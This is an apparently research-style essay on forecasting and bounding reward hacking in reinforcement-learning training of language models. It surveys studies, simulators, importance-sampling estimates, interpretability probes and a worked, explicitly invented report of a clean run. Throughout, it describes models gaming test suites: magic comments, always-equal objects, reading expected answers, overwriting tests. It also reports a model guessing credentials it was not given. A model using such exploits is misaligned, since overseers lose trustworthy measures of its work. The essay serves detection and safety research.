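### How much optimization the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that a reward model trained on more comparisons withstands more optimization, but they did not find a clean law for this relationship. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one for a proxy trained on M comparisons and a policy limited to K nats of KL divergence.

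Their model treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of all answers are relevant to any one prompt. They prove that no policy can then gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Both limits follow from the fact that the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 ln N) above average. A KL budget of K nats is enough to pick the best of roughly e^K answers, which is about σ√(2K) above average. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and has no information about any others. The smaller limit applies, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like ln(pM).

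With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, ln(pM) is 8.0 nats, and ten times as much data would add only 2.3 nats. But p is a stylized quantity that developers can't readily measure. If it were 0.1%, the budget would be 5.7 nats, and if it were 10%, 10.3 nats. For best-of-n, those two budgets correspond to about 800 and 80,000 samples. The rule is therefore a better guide to how a budget should grow with the data than to how large it should be.

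Staying below ln(pM) nats also doesn't guarantee safety, because the theorem caps the gain from optimization but doesn't rule out a loss. The argument that a policy can come close to the cap uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy harder can't lower the expected gold reward. A real reward model has no such guarantee, and a policy might exploit it well below ln(pM) nats. Beyond ln(pM) nats, further optimization can add little gold reward and may still reduce it.

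In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M, 80.3% for one in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

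The results clearly favour logarithmic growth but barely separate √(ln M) from ln M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, although tests on the two larger proxies with noiseless labels favoured √(ln M). The two curves are hard to tell apart because ln M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Extending them to 30 million comparisons would add a further 59% of the rise seen so far under √(ln M), and 74% under ln M.

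These experiments didn't test the budget rule, because the researchers used the gold reward to locate each peak. They also didn't train a policy. Their second optimization method reweighted the same 8,192 answers to favor high-scoring ones, so neither method could reveal an exploit missing from those answers. If a proxy's gold reward was still rising at n = 8,192, its recorded peak is only a lower limit, as the onset is in a censored run. The law also can't be applied directly to a coding model rewarded by a test suite, because a test suite has no M.

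### Sudden drops

These curves all bend gradually, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found proxies for which the true reward dropped abruptly as models grew. They trained policies on nine flawed proxies across four simulated environments: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

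The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. Four of those falls were what Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, sudden changes in behaviour at some model size. Three were in traffic control and one was in the epidemic task.

In one traffic task, a policy controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller models merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed went up, but so did the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

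Data from the smaller models showed little sign of this, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends isn't enough to ensure safety. Engineers running accelerated tests face a similar problem when high stress causes a new kind of failure. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller model. Every detector they report did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

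The networks were tiny by current standards, and one trusted policy had a single hidden layer of four units. The transitions appeared between separately trained models of different sizes, so they don't show how fast the true reward would fall within one run. The result also depends on how optimization pressure is measured. The paper lists an Atari proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement as causing no misalignment, but in a test of training time on what appears to be the same proxy, the true reward rose and then fell.

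In a single training setup, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, but the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. A curve fitted to the first 100 steps would have shown steady improvement.

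The true reward fell in two stages. At first the model wrote more programs that passed the proxy tests but only part of the complete suite. Outright hacking became common later. Beigi and colleagues defined it as passing at least 80% of the proxy tests and less than 10% of the complete ones, and it didn't reach a sustained 25% of rollouts until about step 164. It then rose to about 65%. The true reward had therefore been falling for about 60 steps before hacking was common. Regular checks with the complete tests could have caught the decline, even though an early forecast would have missed it.

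An exploit can cause a sharp drop because it barely affects average performance while it is rare. If honest rollouts succeed 60% of the time and 0.1% of rollouts switch to an exploit, the true pass rate falls by 0.06 percentage points. In the earlier calculation, detecting even a two-point fall took about 9,800 rollouts per checkpoint. A curve fitted before the exploit spreads therefore contains practically no information about it.

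Other runs decline more gently, including that of the medical model Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak verifier. Smooth curves may describe proxies with many small errors, such as learned judges, better than test suites in which one exploit earns a full score, but these few experiments differ too much to establish that.

Extrapolating from one model to another is no safer when the exploit is discrete. Of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack without earlier examples of cheating, and one could not have picked them out by size.

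### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Extrapolation is easier when the model stays fixed and only the number of queries grows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of extrapolation to predict failures that a small evaluation is unlikely to contain. Sampling one answer to a query shows only whether that answer was harmful, so the paper estimates the query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour. This probability can be informative even if no sampled answer has shown the behaviour.

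They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions the upper tail is close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

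ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The straight line implies that the exponent shrinks in size by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, to about −2.7 at 10,000 queries and −1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. Sampling one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour at all.

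Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the corresponding base models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They mostly forecast the probability of one specific harmful text, because a single pass through the model gives it exactly. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries were too low 72% of the time.

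The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Such forecasts are usually informative but occasionally useless, and the fitted line alone is not enough to identify the useless ones.

The method did worse in a later test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts from WildChat that were labeled "toxic". They forecast the highest probability, across a set of prompts, that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the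 number of prompts grew only about eightfold.

The forecast is reliable only if the tail stays straight and the evaluation includes the kinds of query that turn out to be worst. Schwarzer and Niekum built a test in which the second condition usually fails. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimized attacks. A sample of 44 prompts contains no such attack about 87% of the time, compared with about 6% for a sample of 891. A line fitted to a small sample with no attacks describes only the ordinary prompts. An undiscovered exploit that works on a few unusual tasks would cause the same error.

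Newer methods have a similar limitation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the chance that any of n new queries exceeds a risk threshold, assuming the new queries come from the same distribution as the evaluated ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that searching for the worst queries instead finds failures but doesn't show how probable they are under the reference distribution.

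The method could help forecast reward hacking at a single checkpoint. Developers could pick a known exploit, such as a line of code that overwrites the tests, and calculate the probability that the model writes it on each of 1,000 tasks. They could then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the maximum across 100,000 similar tasks. They could also estimate the run's current hazard, which is the chance that the next batch of rollouts contains the exploit, even if no rollout has contained it so far.

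The forecast can't be extended through training, because each update changes the model and therefore every elicitation probability. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately changed the tail by fine-tuning models until the forecasts became accurate. In the password test, this cut the squared error about sixtyfold and lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. Rewarding an exploit instead raises its probability, and no line fitted to the starting model's scores could have predicted how fast Prime Intellect's planted words spread. Developers would have to repeat the forecast at each checkpoint, and each forecast would hold only until the policy had changed appreciably.

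## Forecasting the onset of hacking before it appears

A count of zero hacks uses very little of the data from a training run. Developers also have saved checkpoints, stored rollouts and a record of what the model learned and when, and any of these might show a change before hacking becomes visible. In 2026, three research groups tried to forecast hacking from this kind of data. Deng and colleagues simulate how training shifts the mix of answers to each task. EleutherAI estimates the probability of exploits too rare to count, and Beigi and colleagues test whether a model has learned to predict what its proxy accepts.

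### Simulating a recipe

For each training task, Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, stores only the probabilities that the next answer is correct, a hack or something else. It contains no language model. The researchers estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the untrained policy up to 1,024 times per task. The simulator then repeatedly draws a batch of answers at random from the stored probabilities and adjusts those probabilities according to which answers earned reward.

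The adjustment works on log ratios. Suppose a task starts with 39% correct answers, 1% hacks and 60% other answers. The ratio of correct answers to others is 0.65, and the ratio of hacks to others is about 0.017. Training adds an offset Δ to the logarithm of each ratio. With offsets of 0.5 for correct answers and 2 for hacks, the task would have about 49% correct answers and 5.6% hacks.

Leaving out a smoothing term, each batch changes an offset as follows:

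Δ_new = Δ + η(A × Δ + b)

Here η follows the learning rate, A amplifies or shrinks the offset that training has produced so far, and b adds a new shift. Both A and b depend on the batch. SimHack calculates each answer's advantage as GRPO does, then uses learned weights to set how strongly that answer affects every other task. A rewarded hack on one task can therefore make hacking more likely on tasks outside the batch.

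The researchers set these weights to the values that make the answers in a set of reference runs most probable. Their 325 runs cover 33 recipes and more than 19 million rollouts, but for the main test they used only ten reference runs, all of a 0.6-billion-parameter model under one recipe. SimHack then simulated 100 runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under each of eight recipes, which differed in task order, learning rate or rollouts per task.

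The table compares SimHack's forecasts with the earlier benchmark, in which five real runs of a recipe predict the other five.

| | SimHack | Five real runs of the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss on the 20th percentile of onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The simulator, though fitted to a smaller model, forecasts better than five real runs of the target recipe because the median of five runs is noisy, whereas 100 simulated runs average out most of the noise. If the comparison had used means instead of medians, a forecast equal to the mean of all ten real runs would have had half the error of the five-run forecast, or about 12%. SimHack's error is therefore about what noise in the real runs alone would produce.

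The last row of the table matters more to a developer who wants to stop before hacking starts, because it concerns the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. On that row, SimHack was barely better than five real runs overall, but for the recipe with 32 rollouts per task, its loss was almost four times theirs.

Treating the final step as the onset in runs without one probably also inflates the rank correlations, because both methods would then rank the recipe with the lower learning rate last. Without that recipe, the correlation would fall to about 0.78 for SimHack and 0.50 for the five real runs.

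SimHack uses little enough compute to screen many recipes. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to pick four hand-designed task orders, then trained real models on them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders, and accuracy before onset was slightly higher. This is good evidence that the simulator can rank recipes, although the chosen orders only delayed hacking.

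### What the starting rate can predict

A much simpler forecast would use only the starting policy's hacking rate. In Prime Intellect's planted-word experiments, that rate roughly predicted how soon each word spread. But in Deng and colleagues' coding runs, a policy that hacked more before training could take substantially longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. The forecast would also give the same onset for every recipe that shares a starting policy, even if the recipes differ in task order, learning rate or number of rollouts.

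Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, had more success with a narrower question, which of several exploits a policy will adopt first within one run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a second model judging whether each answer matched the reference. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers calculated its exposure:

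exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2, although the judge accepts it at a higher rate. In all 12 main runs where a pattern took hold, the pattern with the highest exposure did so first. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was first in six of them. The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

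In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded their forecasts before training. They predicted the right pattern every time, and every onset fell inside the forecast window, though earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the forecast step.

These results are compatible with SimHack's. All the patterns in one run share a recipe, so exposure can rank them, but the recipe also affects whether any of them spreads. On easy problems, no pattern spread even at an exposure of 9.4, while on hard problems an exposure of 1.9 was sometimes enough. Accepted exploits received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

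Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning. The original model produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and without planting, none took hold within 300 steps. Their forecasts therefore start from exploits that are already common enough to measure.

### Estimating exploits too rare to count

EleutherAI tried to measure exploit rates too low to measure by direct sampling. It used importance sampling, which draws from a second distribution where the rare event is common, then gives each success a smaller weight to correct for the difference. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) had applied this method to single-token outputs, using gradients to guide the search. EleutherAI needed it to work for whole programs that a model writes after reasoning at length.

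The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model, called the donor, on exploits with no reasoning attached. When the donor then reasons about a problem, its reasoning tends to lead towards an exploit while still resembling the original model's. They take the first few words of that reasoning as a prefix y and let the original model continue from there. The estimated exploit rate is

p̂ = average of E × p(y)/q(y)

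where E is 1 if the attempt exploits the checker and 0 if it doesn't, p(y) is the original model's probability of starting with y, and q(y) is the donor's. The average runs over the attempts at each problem, then over the problems. For example, suppose the donor produces each prefix 1 time in 100 and the original model 1 time in 10 million. Each success then has a weight of 1 in 100,000. If 4% of the continuations contain an exploit, the estimated rate is 4 in 10 million.

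It helps considerably if the donor is a copy of the same model. This donor's five-word prefixes typically had a probability of about 1 in 7 million under the original model, compared with 1 in 3 trillion for prefixes that Claude wrote. The donor's prefixes also led to exploits eight times as often as Claude's.

The test used EleutherAI's exploit library, which had grown to about 1,200 coding problems. Each problem has a flawed checker and a secure one, and a program counts as a hack if it passes the first and fails the second. One flawed checker skips every test if the program contains a certain comment. Another lets the program supply its own validator. A third, which is harder to exploit, leaves the expected answers in memory, where a program can find them by inspecting the code that called it.

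EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B on 14 exploit types and measured how often it used other types. The training was supervised, so the model imitated worked examples of hacking instead of discovering hacks through reward. This allowed many more experiments, gave a smoother learning curve, and avoided software problems with reinforcement learning. But onset is hard to forecast because models discover hacks by chance and because hacks compete with honest solutions, and supervised training removed both of these factors.

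| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct sampling | Estimate ÷ direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.02 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 |

(EleutherAI prints ratios ten times smaller for checkpoints 6 and 25, which don't match its own rates.)

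Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. The last three estimates exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability and shows how noisy the weighted average is. Errors this large would badly mislead someone planning the hypothetical run of 102,400 rollouts. At the first checkpoint, the estimate implies about 0.0003 exploits over the whole run, while the directly sampled rate implies about 30.

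The weighted average is correct in theory, but a few prefixes carry nearly all the weight, and a finite sample usually misses them. The donor's prefixes mention exploiting the checker from the start, but most early exploits didn't begin that way. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in 3 of 4 exploits (75%) at checkpoint 6, 35 of 56 (62.5%) at checkpoint 15, and 32 of 192 (16.7%) at checkpoint 44.

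The early exploits therefore looked accidental. The model reasoned about the problem normally and happened to write code that triggered the flaw. The library's hints may make this easier because they present the trick as part of the specification, so a model could add a magic comment because the prompt seems to require it. An estimate of deliberate cheating leaves out exploits found this way, which are more common.

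The method did better on four harder exploit types that never appeared in direct samples before checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, the estimate was 82% of the measured rate. The earlier estimates cannot be checked, because finding no exploits in 64 attempts at each of 62 tasks shows only that the rate was probably below 0.08%. They were also erratic, falling about 800-fold between checkpoints 6 and 15.

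EleutherAI had more success using the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints to predict whether the rate for an exploit type would ever pass 10%. The slopes perfectly separated the six cases that passed 10% from the ten that didn't. With prefixes written by Claude, the same procedure did no better than guessing.

Eight of the ten negative cases, however, came from training on unrelated data. Separating those from the positives mostly means recognizing which model had practised hacking. The other two negatives came from the model that had practised hacking, and an uninformative score would rank all six positives above those two 1 time in 28. EleutherAI considers its prediction task much easier than forecasting a real reinforcement learning run.

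### Testing what a model knows about its proxy

Beigi and colleagues look for a change in the model's knowledge, which they call Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (PRIME). At each checkpoint of their coding runs, they show the model a fixed set of programs that pass the proxy tests but fail the complete tests. They ask the model whether each program solves the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass despite failing the task.

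Two other models grade each answer from 0 to 5, and the PRIME score is the share of programs on which all three answers get at least 4. Answers earn high grades for being clear and specific, whether or not they are true, so a model that confidently defends a hack as a correct solution can get full marks on the first question.

In the main experiment, the three abilities emerged in order. The ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, the ability to predict the evaluator at step 47, and the ability to explain exploits at step 103. The combined score reached 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained 25% of rollouts.

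The score also contains information that the current hacking rate doesn't. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints from before onset by both measures and recorded the hacking rate 20 steps later:

| Hacking rate now | Low PRIME score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that rarely hacked but had a high score later hacked more than one that already hacked often but had a low score. Neighbouring checkpoints of a run resemble each other, though, so 200 checkpoints provide much less evidence than 200 separate runs. The 0.35 threshold also describes these runs, and a true forecast would require setting it beforehand.

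PRIME forecasts when hacking will become common, not when it will first appear. The true reward had been falling since about step 100 when the 40-step warning came, and isolated hacks appeared even earlier. In one example from step 40, the model submits an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, and its reasoning treats this as a legitimate solution. A detector that recognized the trick and checked every rollout could have flagged it more than 80 steps before the score crossed its threshold.

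To test whether this knowledge contributes to hacking, the researchers looked for it in the model's activations. For each ability, they subtracted the average activation for low-graded answers from the average for high-graded ones to get a direction. Removing all three directions while the model worked cut its hacking rate by 26 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on ordinary coding only from 61% to 59%. Removing a direction associated with coding success lowered accuracy to 44%.

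The intervention also increased ordinary failures, so the directions aren't specific to cheating. Beigi and colleagues computed them at step 200, after hacking had taken over. Applying them to earlier checkpoints revealed each ability a few steps sooner than the questions did, but a developer watching the run live wouldn't have had the directions yet.

A high PRIME score doesn't guarantee that hacking will follow. At about step 180, the researchers switched one copy of the model to the true reward. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, while its PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed proxy 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas reaching that rate had taken 164 steps the first time. The true reward had removed the model's incentive to exploit the tests but not its ability to do so. Reusing a model that has a high score with a weaker proxy is therefore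 risky, even if the model currently hacks very little.

### Exploits nobody has listed

All three methods depend on someone having found the exploit first. SimHack's reference runs contain the known loophole and plenty of hacking. If it were fitted to the invented clean run, it would have no hacks from which to estimate how hacking spreads. SimHack replaces starting probabilities of zero with a small positive number, so its forecast would partly depend on that arbitrary choice. If the run contained an unlisted exploit, SimHack would classify a program that used it and failed the real tests as "other", and answers in that category don't influence other tasks in the simulation.

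EleutherAI's donor model learns from worked examples of the exploit types that the method then forecasts. It can't be trained without such examples, and even with them the estimates missed unexpected routes to a known exploit.

PRIME comes closest to covering an unlisted exploit, because its questions don't name one. The activation directions also carried over reasonably well to exploit families that the researchers hadn't used to compute them. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes during training, the model moved to the remaining one, and it got better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more. But developers still need example hacks to show the model. The score also stayed near 0.73 when the researchers closed all three known loopholes, so it measures what the model can do and can't show whether the proxy has another loophole.

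PRIME may also miss exploits that begin by accident. The model's reasoning described 82% of the fixed example hacks as correct solutions at step 40, but only 14% at step 200. This fits EleutherAI's finding that deliberate exploitation tends to come later. A policy could start to earn reward from an unlisted flaw well before it can explain the flaw.

The early part of a clean run can still help forecast exploits that developers know to look for. In the CHERRL experiments, the odds ratios that Wang and colleagues calculated from the first 60 steps correctly ordered the later onsets on both tasks, which would happen by chance 1 time in 36. That comparison leaves out the two features that never spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, but researchers have to define a trait before they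 can measure its rate.

An exploit that the policy cannot yet produce leaves nothing to measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulated example in which a trait can neither grow nor shrink if none of the available outputs display it.

Monitors that don't rely on a list of exploits may at least help people notice hacking sooner. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built one from the internal states of an early checkpoint of a coding model, without any model-generated examples of hacking. The unchanged monitor detected hacking in a later checkpoint, after reinforcement learning had amplified the behavior. Such a monitor could reveal an unlisted exploit that is already becoming more common, but it can't detect one that the policy hasn't yet sampled.

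## Claims that a clean run can support

"We saw no reward hacking" can mean anything from "the detector flagged nothing in this run" to "no optimizer could exploit this proxy". The table lists five claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Assumption it rests on | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flagged nothing in this run | The number of rollouts checked and the definition of a hack | The log is complete | A different detector or definition |
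| Repeats of this recipe hack with at most a stated probability | Several full runs with new seeds, and tests of the detector | The seeds are independent draws from one recipe | A new starting model, new tasks, new settings or a new detector |
| Runs extended to a stated length hack with at most a stated probability | Runs of that length, or past failures that show how the hazard changes | The hazard follows the assumed curve after the last tested step | Any change above, or a new learning-rate schedule |
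| Runs with any weaker optimizer than the stress-tested one hack with at most a stated probability | Clean stressed runs, and planted exploits under both settings | The stressed optimizer reaches every exploit at least as soon | A change to a setting that the stress test didn't vary |
| The proxy is not exploitable | A proof about the proxy or the reachable policies | The real system matches the proof's premises | A bug in the checker, or a way around its barriers |

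Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes graded claims about a broader subject, the risk from misaligned models. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", while a supporting claim based on the training process uses the weaker phrase "somewhat unlikely". Its stated limitations include the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

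### Wording the claims

The weakest claim only describes the log: "The detector, which counts as a hack any program that passes the tests without solving the task, flagged none of this run's 102,400 rollouts." The claim should include the definition because many detectors check for only one symptom. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measures reward hacking by how often a model repeats phrases. Its training method scored 7.5, against 13.6 for a comparison method and 11.5 for the original model. But the paper also describes models that inserted stray non-English tokens into stories, which a repetition count isn't designed to catch, so the scores are better evidence of less repetition than of less reward hacking. A log can also be clean because the model misunderstood the task, which explains some of the apparently safe behaviour in the small grid worlds of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*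 (2026).

Repeated runs can support a claim such as "None of ten runs with new seeds was flagged, so with 95% confidence at most 26% of runs of this recipe would be." The claim does not carry over to a new model, even a minor update. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, admittedly tentative test in which two Claude models could cheat on a task. Adding a line about a benchmark of agent behaviour to the prompt cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

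A clean run also no longer supports the claim once new tasks are added, because models that don't hack on standard tasks may do so on harder versions, as Rogero notes. For a finished classifier, adding cases can only make a zero-failure test harder, as Ivrissimtzis and colleagues point out, so a classifier that passes on the larger set also passes on the smaller one. The same isn't true of training, because added tasks change the policy. A new detector is less of a problem if the developers stored the rollouts, because they can run the detector on them.

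A claim about longer runs should include its assumption, such as "If the hazard stays constant, at most 45% of 800-step runs would have a flag," because hacking can start very late. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model trained to pick the better of two research ideas. Near step 24,000, its answers grew very long and its reward dropped sharply. The reward then recovered, but the model's answers were only nine tokens long and skipped the reasoning, which the paper calls reward hacking. A run that stopped at step 20,000 would have missed this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned, late in an extended run, to repeat the same critique. One part of its reward rose while the part for correct outcomes fell.

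A claim about weaker optimizers should name the setting that makes them weaker: "Ten runs with 64 rollouts per task had no flags. If using fewer rollouts never makes an exploit appear sooner, at most 26% of 400-step runs with 16 to 64 rollouts per task would have one." The phrase "any weaker optimizer" is too broad on its own, because in Li and colleagues' experiment with separate wrong answers, a strong KL penalty, which most people would call weaker optimization, left more hacking than no penalty.

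### Why no run can show that a proxy is unexploitable

Suppose a clean run used test suite A. Suite B is identical, except that it also passes any program containing one particular long comment that appears nowhere in the run. With the same seed, suite B would have given every rollout the same score, so training would have produced the same updates and the same log. The developers therefore can't tell from the log which suite they have. More runs rule out more comments, but no finite number of runs can rule out all of them.

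A proof can cover outputs that no run has produced. In the Countdown puzzle, suppose the checker runs on a machine that the model can't write to, checks that the submitted expression uses each number once, and compares the result with the original target. Then, for every possible output, the proxy reward is 1 exactly when the true reward is 1. Alternatively, the developers could leave the checker where it is and let the model submit only an arithmetic expression, so that no reachable policy can edit either file. In both cases, the developers could write, "For every expression the model can submit, the checker awards a point exactly when the expression solves the original puzzle."

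The claim still depends on the checker's code and the barrier around it, but engineers can inspect both. Ordinary coding tasks rarely allow such a proof. Nobody has written down everything that makes a program acceptable, so there is no exact true reward to compare with the test suite.

### A report for the invented run

All the results here are invented. The developers ran the 400-step recipe with ten new seeds and left out the original run because its clean result had prompted the test. They also made 15 control runs, each with one planted exploit, and ten stressed runs with 64 rollouts per task instead of 16. The learning rate was constant, so a longer run would start exactly as these did.

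A run counts as hacking if hacks make up at least 5% of the rollouts at any step, which means at least 13 of 256 in the planned recipe. This threshold was chosen in advance.

| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planned recipe | 10 | No flags in 1,024,000 rollouts |
| Planted exploits starting at 1 in 1,000 rollouts | 5 | 5 runs hacked, 5 flagged |
| Planted exploits starting at 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 2 runs hacked, 2 flagged |
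| Planted exploits starting at 1 in 100,000 | 5 | No runs hacked |
| Stressed recipe | 10 | No flags in 4,096,000 rollouts |
| The five commonest planted exploits under stress | 5 | 5 runs hacked, 5 flagged |

For the planned recipe, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a flagged run is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. The chance of a hacking run could be higher, because the detector might miss some. It flagged all seven hacking runs among the planned-recipe controls. (The stressed controls reuse five of the same exploits, so they don't count again.) Combining two estimates at 95% confidence requires a stricter 97.5% bound on each:

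chance of a flagged run ≤ 1 − 0.025^(1/10) = 30.8%

share of hacking runs that the detector flags ≥ 0.025^(1/7) = 59.0%

chance of a hacking run ≤ 30.8% / 59.0% = 52%

The stressed runs help with a planned extension to 800 steps. Each of the five exploits reached the 5% threshold sooner under stress. The smallest speed-up was from step 240 to step 150, an acceleration factor of 1.6, so a stressed run of 400 steps might stand for 640 planned ones. With a constant hazard, the 20 clean runs then represent 10 × 400 + 10 × 640 = 10,400 steps, and the bound on the chance of a flag within 800 steps is

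1 − 0.05^(800/10,400) = 21%

An undiscovered exploit might not speed up at all, in which case each stressed run counts as only 400 steps. The bounds for an 800-step run are:

| Hazard | Planned runs only | Stressed runs count as 400 steps | Stressed runs count as 640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (b = 1) | 45% | 26% | 21% |
| Steeply rising (b = 3) | 91% | 70% | 38% |

The developers choose the middle column, since five exploits with one run each under each setting are thin evidence for a factor of 1.6. Their report could read:

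> *(Invented.)* We trained ten new seeds of this recipe for 400 steps, with 16 rollouts per task, and the detector flagged none of the 1,024,000 rollouts. With 95% confidence, at most 26% of such runs would have a flag and, if real exploits are as easy to detect as our planted ones, at most 52% would hack. The model learned all five planted exploits that started at 1 in 1,000 rollouts, two of five at 1 in 10,000 and none of five at 1 in 100,000, so our runs are weak evidence against exploits that start much below 1 in 1,000. Ten runs with 64 rollouts per task also had no flags. If using fewer rollouts never makes an exploit appear sooner, at most 26% of 400-step runs with 16 to 64 rollouts per task would have a flag. If the chance of a first flag at each step is also constant, the same limit applies to 800-step runs of the planned recipe, but if that chance rises steeply, the figure could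 be 70%. We do not claim that the test suite is unexploitable, and these figures no longer apply if we change the starting model, the tasks, the detector or any setting other than those varied here.

### Three published statements

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes screening training episodes for misuse of credentials. On a fixed set of environments that earlier models had also trained on, Mythos 5.1 "was not flagged a single time". This is the weakest of the five claims because it covers only one behaviour and one set of environments. In that section, Anthropic says the classifier flags only clear-cut cases, but doesn't report its sensitivity, the number of episodes or steps, or any repeat seeds. Without the number of episodes, readers can't calculate an upper bound on the flag rate. Zero flags in 30,000 independent episodes would put the rate below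 0.01%, and zero in 300,000 would put it below 0.001%.

That zero doesn't support the stronger claim that the model leaves credentials alone, and Anthropic doesn't suggest it does. Over the full training mix, which included newer environments, the classifier flagged 0.43% of episodes, including attempts the model abandoned. In a separate test, the model faced a login screen without being given a password, and it tried to guess the credentials every time.

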